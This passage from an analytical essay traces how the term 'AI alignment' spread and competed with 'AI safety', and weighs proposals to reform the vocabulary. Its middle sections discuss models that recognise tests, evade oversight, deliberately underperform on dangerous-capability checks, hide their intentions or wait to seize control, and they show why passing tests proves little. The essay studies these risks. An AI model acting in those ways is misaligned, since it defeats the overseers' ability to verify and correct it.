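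The next task is to list each person's earlier contacts with MIRI, with Russell's group and with OpenAI's language-model work. A contact might be a citation, a joint paper, a shared employer or a reply on a forum. A standard statistical model for the timing of events could then estimate how much each kind of contact matters:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β_M Mᵢ(t) + β_R Rᵢ(t) + β_O Oᵢ(t))

Here hᵢ(t) is the rate at which person i, who has not yet used the word, starts using it at time t. M, R and O count that person's contacts with MIRI, Russell's group and OpenAI up to time t, and h₀(t) is the background rate, which rises as the word becomes common everywhere. If exp(β_M) were 1.5, each additional contact with MIRI would be associated with a 50% higher rate of adoption.

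Such a result could still mislead, because people who read MIRI's papers are already interested in the problem and might have adopted any fashionable name for it. The researcher could check this by running the same analysis on "AI safety", a term MIRI did not favour. If contact with MIRI predicted both terms equally well, that contact would mostly be a sign of interest in the subject. Copied quirks of wording or spelling would be more convincing than statistics. The misspelling "corribility" appears in both of AAAI's lists, which shows that the second came from the first, and scholars use shared errors in the same way to trace how medieval manuscripts were copied from one another.

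davidad's claim predicts that most people who took up the word between 2015 and 2018 had earlier contact with MIRI or with someone who had got it there, and that they usually wrote "AI alignment" without "value". If Russell's line mattered more, many early users should have written "value alignment" and cited his comment or the 2016 paper, with no sign of having read MIRI. The language-model account predicts a surge of first uses after January 2022 by people whose first alignment paper was about training such models.

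To test the stronger version of davidad's claim, the researcher could delete every link that runs through MIRI and count how many later users still have a route to the word. If most had none, MIRI would have been necessary to the word's spread as well as early in using it. The answer would depend heavily on Christiano, because so many of the routes to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic seem to run through him. His 2017 emails with Bensinger would therefore be more useful evidence than several thousand ordinary papers.

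## Whether one word should cover all of this

Researchers who learned "alignment" from MIRI, from Russell's group or from work on language models now use the word for different kinds of work, often at the same conferences. Some want to restore a single meaning, others want to add a qualifier to every use, and a few would drop the word. The choice matters most if the different meanings lead researchers to pursue different problems, because clearer terms would then change what they work on.

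### What is aligned, and with what

Jha and colleagues argue that the meanings do conflict. They begin with the grammar of "aligned", which relates two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what must be aligned and what it must match. Most arguments about alignment concern what the AI should match, such as its operator's intentions or everyone's values. Jha and colleagues think people also disagree about what they are trying to align, often without noticing.

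They describe three ideals. One is "task reliability", under which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. Researchers try to make measurable behaviour on particular tasks match what the developers intended. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is an example. The ideal is demanding because any output that falls short of full competence counts as misaligned in that respect, so a translation program that picks a clumsy word is slightly misaligned.

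"Social judiciousness" applies to an AI in the setting where people use it. The AI is misaligned if its outputs there create, continue or worsen harmful trends in society. The standard comes from outside the company that built it. A video recommender that won as many clicks as its designers hoped but left its users addicted or polarised would be reliable but not judicious.

"Takeover avoidance" concerns the aims of future systems that could outwit people. Such a system is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the real world. An assistant that answers every question perfectly while it waits for a chance to seize control is misaligned in this sense, but the clumsy translator is not.

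None of these quite matches Christiano's definition, in which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that tries to help and fails is unreliable, but it isn't trying to take over. Jha and colleagues say their list is incomplete.

### Fewer false statements

Their main example of a conflict is the effort to stop "hallucination", in which language models confidently state falsehoods. A developer who trains a model to hallucinate less makes it more reliable, and society probably benefits too, because users pick up and repeat fewer errors.

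People who worry about takeover may still object, because they fear systems that are too competent, and a more accurate picture of the world makes a model more competent. If the model also understands its own situation better, it may be better at noticing tests, evading oversight or deliberately doing badly on checks for dangerous abilities.

Two researchers could accept the same error rates and still disagree about whether to go ahead with the training, because nobody can infer from an error rate how likely the model is to have a hidden harmful aim. Let p be that likelihood, and q the chance that the model would succeed if it had such an aim, so that the risk is p × q. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training halves the model's false answers, from 10% to 5%, but raises q from 1% to 2%. The risk then doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% if p is 10%, but stays at zero if p is zero.

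The conflict also depends on how a developer reduces falsehoods. One way is to train a model to admit ignorance, which need not teach it anything about its overseers. Jha and colleagues concede that suitable countermeasures might remove the objection. They don't measure how often such training makes models better at scheming, and leave that question to later research.

Jha and colleagues trace another conflict to the difference between doing what people want and avoiding everything they don't want. The two requirements are logically the same, but in practice testers can check whether a model solves a set of mathematics problems and can't check every way it might go wrong. A model can therefore improve on the tasks that developers test and get worse elsewhere. They cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the company's GPT-4.5 on one test. Similarly, a developer who trains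 a model never to write down objectionable reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions.

### Whether the conflict is exaggerated

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that a single concept of alignment could include all these concerns, or that people differ only in their values. They reply that if a change advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unite the two, just as nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time.

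This reply is too quick. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, yet doctors manage with one concept of health. Yudkowsky's "good outcomes" could likewise cover both fewer falsehoods and no takeover, with gains in one weighed against losses in the other. The example does show that "this makes AI more aligned" is unclear until the speaker says how they weigh the two. Jha and colleagues are more persuasive about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority probably find it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts.

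A more modest objection is that the ideals can conflict but seldom do. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several ideals, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data. They think outside audits could help too, but only if auditors know what to look for. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating the ideals, so an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the worry was demographic bias, or the reverse. Jha and colleagues say that anyone who claims the ideals rarely conflict must argue for it, but they haven't met the same standard by showing that conflicts are common.

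The last objection is that they offer no surveys, interviews or counts. They answer that researchers must separate the concepts before they can measure conflicts between them. That is a good reason to do the conceptual work first, but it doesn't show how much the ideals compete in practice.

They recommend that researchers state what they are aligning and to what standard, and that large conferences sort submissions and reviewers accordingly. Roytburg and Miller, who found that safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together, want shared venues and research programmes instead. In their view, safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, ethics research treats it as a problem of justice, and the two are complementary. Jha and colleagues call such plans premature. They also cite Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence about citations, although it measured co-authorship.

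### Making a system aligned and knowing that it is

Krueger makes a different complaint in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, where he lists five confusions that the word encourages and argues that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. He most emphasizes the confusion between alignment and "assurance", by which he means being able to tell whether a system is aligned. Developers train a model by trial and error and can't simply read its goals afterwards, so they might succeed in aligning it without being able to show it, or fail without noticing. Krueger writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it really means that the model is aligned as far as the company can tell.

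The gap can be large even when a model passes every test. Suppose that, before testing, a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model always passes, but a misaligned one also passes 90% of the time because it recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is aligned is:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

The perfect score raises confidence by only three percentage points. If misaligned models passed only 10% of the time, the same score would raise confidence to about 91%. A company that reports the score without saying how often a misaligned model would get it leaves out the most important figure.

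*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that anyone will close this gap completely. It cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general computing system, whether the system has a given non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. This is a worst-case result, so developers may still be able to verify a narrow property of a restricted system, such as whether an agent can take only approved actions.

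LaCroix would count assurance as part of alignment. He analyses alignment by a system's objectives, what people can know about the system and whose interests count. On his account, an AI with perfectly specified objectives can still fail to be aligned if nobody can monitor or verify its outputs. This would stop companies from claiming alignment without evidence, but, oddly, a system could also stop being aligned because someone switched off the monitor.

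Krueger's other four confusions also involve mistaking a smaller achievement for a larger one:

- People speak of AIs as simply "aligned", although the match is never perfect and nobody knows how close is close enough.
- They confuse a tool that behaves as intended with an agent they could safely trust with "the keys to the kingdom".
- They suggest that present methods will work on superintelligence.
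- They assume that solving the technical problem would prevent catastrophe, though AIs might be faithfully aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people.

His claim that the word always misleads people towards reassurance is less secure, because he chose examples of confusion that overstate progress. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that AI's suggestive vocabulary, including "alignment", feeds both hype and panic. Someone who hears that a "misaligned" model got a date wrong may think the model is hostile when it only made an error.

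### How "safety" and "alignment" changed places

"Alignment" now sounds more respectable than "safety" to some researchers, although it was once the more specific name for work on existential risk. Krueger writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about existential risk adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work more acceptable, by grouping it with ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. In his view, this partly succeeded but diluted the term, and others began to use "AI alignment" for the problem of stopping a superintelligent AI from turning on people.

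In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to existential risk. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* favors the term for that specificity, as a way to set existential risk apart from other ethical and security concerns.

"Alignment" then gained an everyday commercial use through language models, while "AI safety" again became shorthand for existential safety. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He also says that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss it, which led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security".

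His thesis is good evidence of how one specialist saw the field in 2021, but the reversal itself rests mostly on a single conversation. Soares also wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022) that "alignment" was sliding backwards. He preferred it to "safety" but said he might need a new word soon. In 2014, MIRI's circle had rejected name after name because of what outsiders might hear in them, and within eight years "alignment" had the same problem.

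### Proposals to repair the vocabulary

One remedy is to return to the original broad meaning, in which alignment covers whatever makes advanced AI turn out well. A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion argued for this on historical grounds, blaming much of the confusion on Christiano's narrower definition. Christiano replied that people who define the word so broadly can't complain when others stretch it. He also questioned the history. In his 2016 Stanford talk, Yudkowsky introduced alignment with a robot whose goals differ from ours, and the problems he then discussed were about giving an AI the right goals. But Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry, which has the broad definition, was older than he had thought.

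Großmann raises another problem for any definition based on outcomes. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers could reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers later did great harm, people judging by results would have to call the same AI misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. He prefers to judge a system against a target fixed in advance, as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

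A second remedy is to keep the word and always qualify it. Christiano did this when he began to write "intent alignment" for his own meaning. Jha and colleagues recommend it for experiments on present-day models. The term "preference alignment" would make clear that the researchers are studying something like a model's preferences as a stand-in for the aims of a future superintelligence. Critics could then question whether the stand-in is a good one without rejecting the worry about superintelligence.

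But each qualifier gives readers another term to learn, and researchers have already written about thick, collective, socioaffective, decolonial and bidirectional alignment. Writers also drop qualifiers, as MIRI did with "value" when it shortened the title of its 2016 agenda. And a qualifier helps only if its own meaning is clear, and the meaning of "value" often isn't.

A writer on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum proposed splitting the subject in two. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. The writer compared the current situation to a single field of "Gud Car Studies" that lumps engine designers together with people who build navigation systems. The writer worried that almost all the technical work concerned aimability and that, without a name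 of its own, the choice of goals might fall to unscrupulous people.

The split assumes that a method for aiming an AI works about equally well for any goal. Grietzer (2024) doubts this in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, a precursor to the paper by Jha and colleagues. A goal that is easy to specify with one training method may be nearly impossible to specify with another. Human ratings, for instance, might teach a model to write polite letters but not to protect people's interests over decades, because no rater can observe the results over that long. If so, the choice of method narrows the choice of goal. Grietzer also counts six problems that people call "the alignment problem", including making an AI's reasoning intelligible and protecting human agency, and it isn't obvious how to divide these between two words.

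Krueger prefers "existential safety" for the goal of preventing AI from destroying humanity, and would reserve "alignment" for one technical means to it. He developed the idea with Andrew Critch in a 2020 research agenda. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praises Critch for separating existential safety from safety in general, and "delegation" from "alignment". The new term can include government policy, coordination between companies and methods of assurance. It also lets people ask whether better alignment reduces the danger at all. Krueger suspects that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase demand for AI.

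One objection is that listeners will shorten "existential safety" to "safety" and think of self-driving cars again. Another is that "existential risk" covers more than extinction, including disasters that humanity survives with its prospects permanently reduced. The blunter "notkilleveryoneism" has supporters, but a commenter on Grietzer's post warned that the word would make journalists take the subject less seriously. And no name for existential risk could replace every use of "alignment". In *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, even a commenter who wanted to keep that focus conceded that "AI alignment" had probably never referred only to it.

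### Whose values the word leaves out

Many critics closer to AI ethics would not be satisfied by any of these names, because they object that talk of alignment with "human values" hides a choice about whose values count. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to a political slogan that everyone can support because nobody has said what it requires. Developers can't stay that vague when they collect data, because someone has to hire the raters and write their instructions, and doing so means choosing whose values to use.

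Kirk and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether they are collecting judgements of general quality or of named traits such as honesty, and whether they define those traits for the raters or let the raters interpret them. Disagreement between raters is an error to remove if the researchers have defined "harmless" themselves, but it may be what they want to study if they have left the word open.

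In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often alignment research leaves values undefined or doesn't specify whose they are. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them and kept the 94 that seriously addressed value alignment. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% named no specific group whose values the AI should follow, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Smart and colleagues object that this substitution reduces complex, culturally rooted commitments to a choice between two answers.

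The sample partly explains the last figure. All four starting papers are about training models on human preferences, so the papers citing them were likely to use preferences too. The other figures are also less reliable than they look. Two readers agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, but they would often have agreed by chance because most papers did not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.22. That scale can understate agreement when most answers are the same, and the readers settled many disagreements by discussion, but the 79% is still best read as "most".

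LaCroix and colleagues think the ambiguity also benefits companies. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, while the technical work usually consists of improving a narrow measure, such as a reward model's score. A company can benefit from the moral suggestion, then say it meant only the technical sense when someone challenges it. They consider this effect foreseeable but don't claim it is always deliberate. They point out that engineers once called a program buggy when it did something unintended, and didn't see this as a clash of values.

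They recommend plain technical wording and quote a precedent from the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers to label parts of a program with strings like "G0034" instead of words like "UNDERSTAND". Plain wording such as "We trained the model on the ratings of 40 contractors" would lead readers to ask whose values count. But OpenAI's InstructGPT team did say this in a paper that also used the word "alignment", so using the word doesn't prevent candour. Describing each method plainly would also leave the aim that the methods share without a name.

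### The case for a broad word

A commenter on Grietzer's post defended "alignment" by comparing it with "ethics", which covers both designing rules for organ donation and asking whether moral claims can be true, but is still more informative than "philosophy". Someone replied that a term for the whole family of problems would be reasonable, but that people were diluting this one and talking past each other. Their example was a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference where "alignment" mostly meant reliable performance.

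Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* makes a stronger case for vagueness, though about "safety". It calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning that different communities can work on it together with only a loose shared understanding of it. The Alignment Forum shows that this can happen with "alignment" too, since its members might never have shared a site if they had needed to agree on a definition first.

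The word has done less to unite safety and ethics researchers, though both speak of aligning AI with human values. Nobody knows whether they would be further apart without it. Others want to keep the cooperation but reduce the vagueness. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for the field's subcommunities to share terminology as well as conferences and journals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a standard taxonomy, noting that "alignment" can mean alignment with a single user or with the values of society. However, a company that benefits from the broad meaning has little reason to adopt such a taxonomy.

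### Evidence that people misunderstand each other

The best-documented misunderstandings are between specialists. Christiano mistook the broad definition for imprecise usage, and if Bensinger's account is right, Russell and MIRI had already misunderstood each other about the word in 2014. These people knew the subject as well as anyone, so outsiders presumably misunderstand the term at least as often.

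Other reports are weaker. The person who proposed "aimability" ran Twitter polls in which respondents split about evenly between the two meanings, but people who answer such polls are not a representative sample. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, a participant recalls that explaining alignment ideas to machine-learning researchers was laborious and that their objections seemed nitpicky. This is one side's account, and the writer attributes part of the trouble to motivated reasoning, which a new word wouldn't fix. The papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed leave "values" undefined, but that doesn't show that readers were misled.

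Evidence about the public and officials is even thinner, although the warnings about them are the most serious. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give access to its archives because the company claimed its method was value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. That would be a real case of confusing alignment with assurance. But they cite earlier work by one of them for it, and they don't report what the officials took "aligned" to mean. The misdirected audits that Jha and colleagues fear under the AI Act are hypothetical.

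Researchers could test the warnings by showing two groups of officials the same test results, telling one group that the model is "highly aligned" and the other that it followed instructions in 95% of test cases. They would then ask both groups whether the model shares their values, whether it would behave the same way outside the tests and whether anyone could tell. If both groups gave the same answers, changing the word would probably do little to protect the public. If the first group were much more confident, Krueger would have the evidence his argument now lacks.
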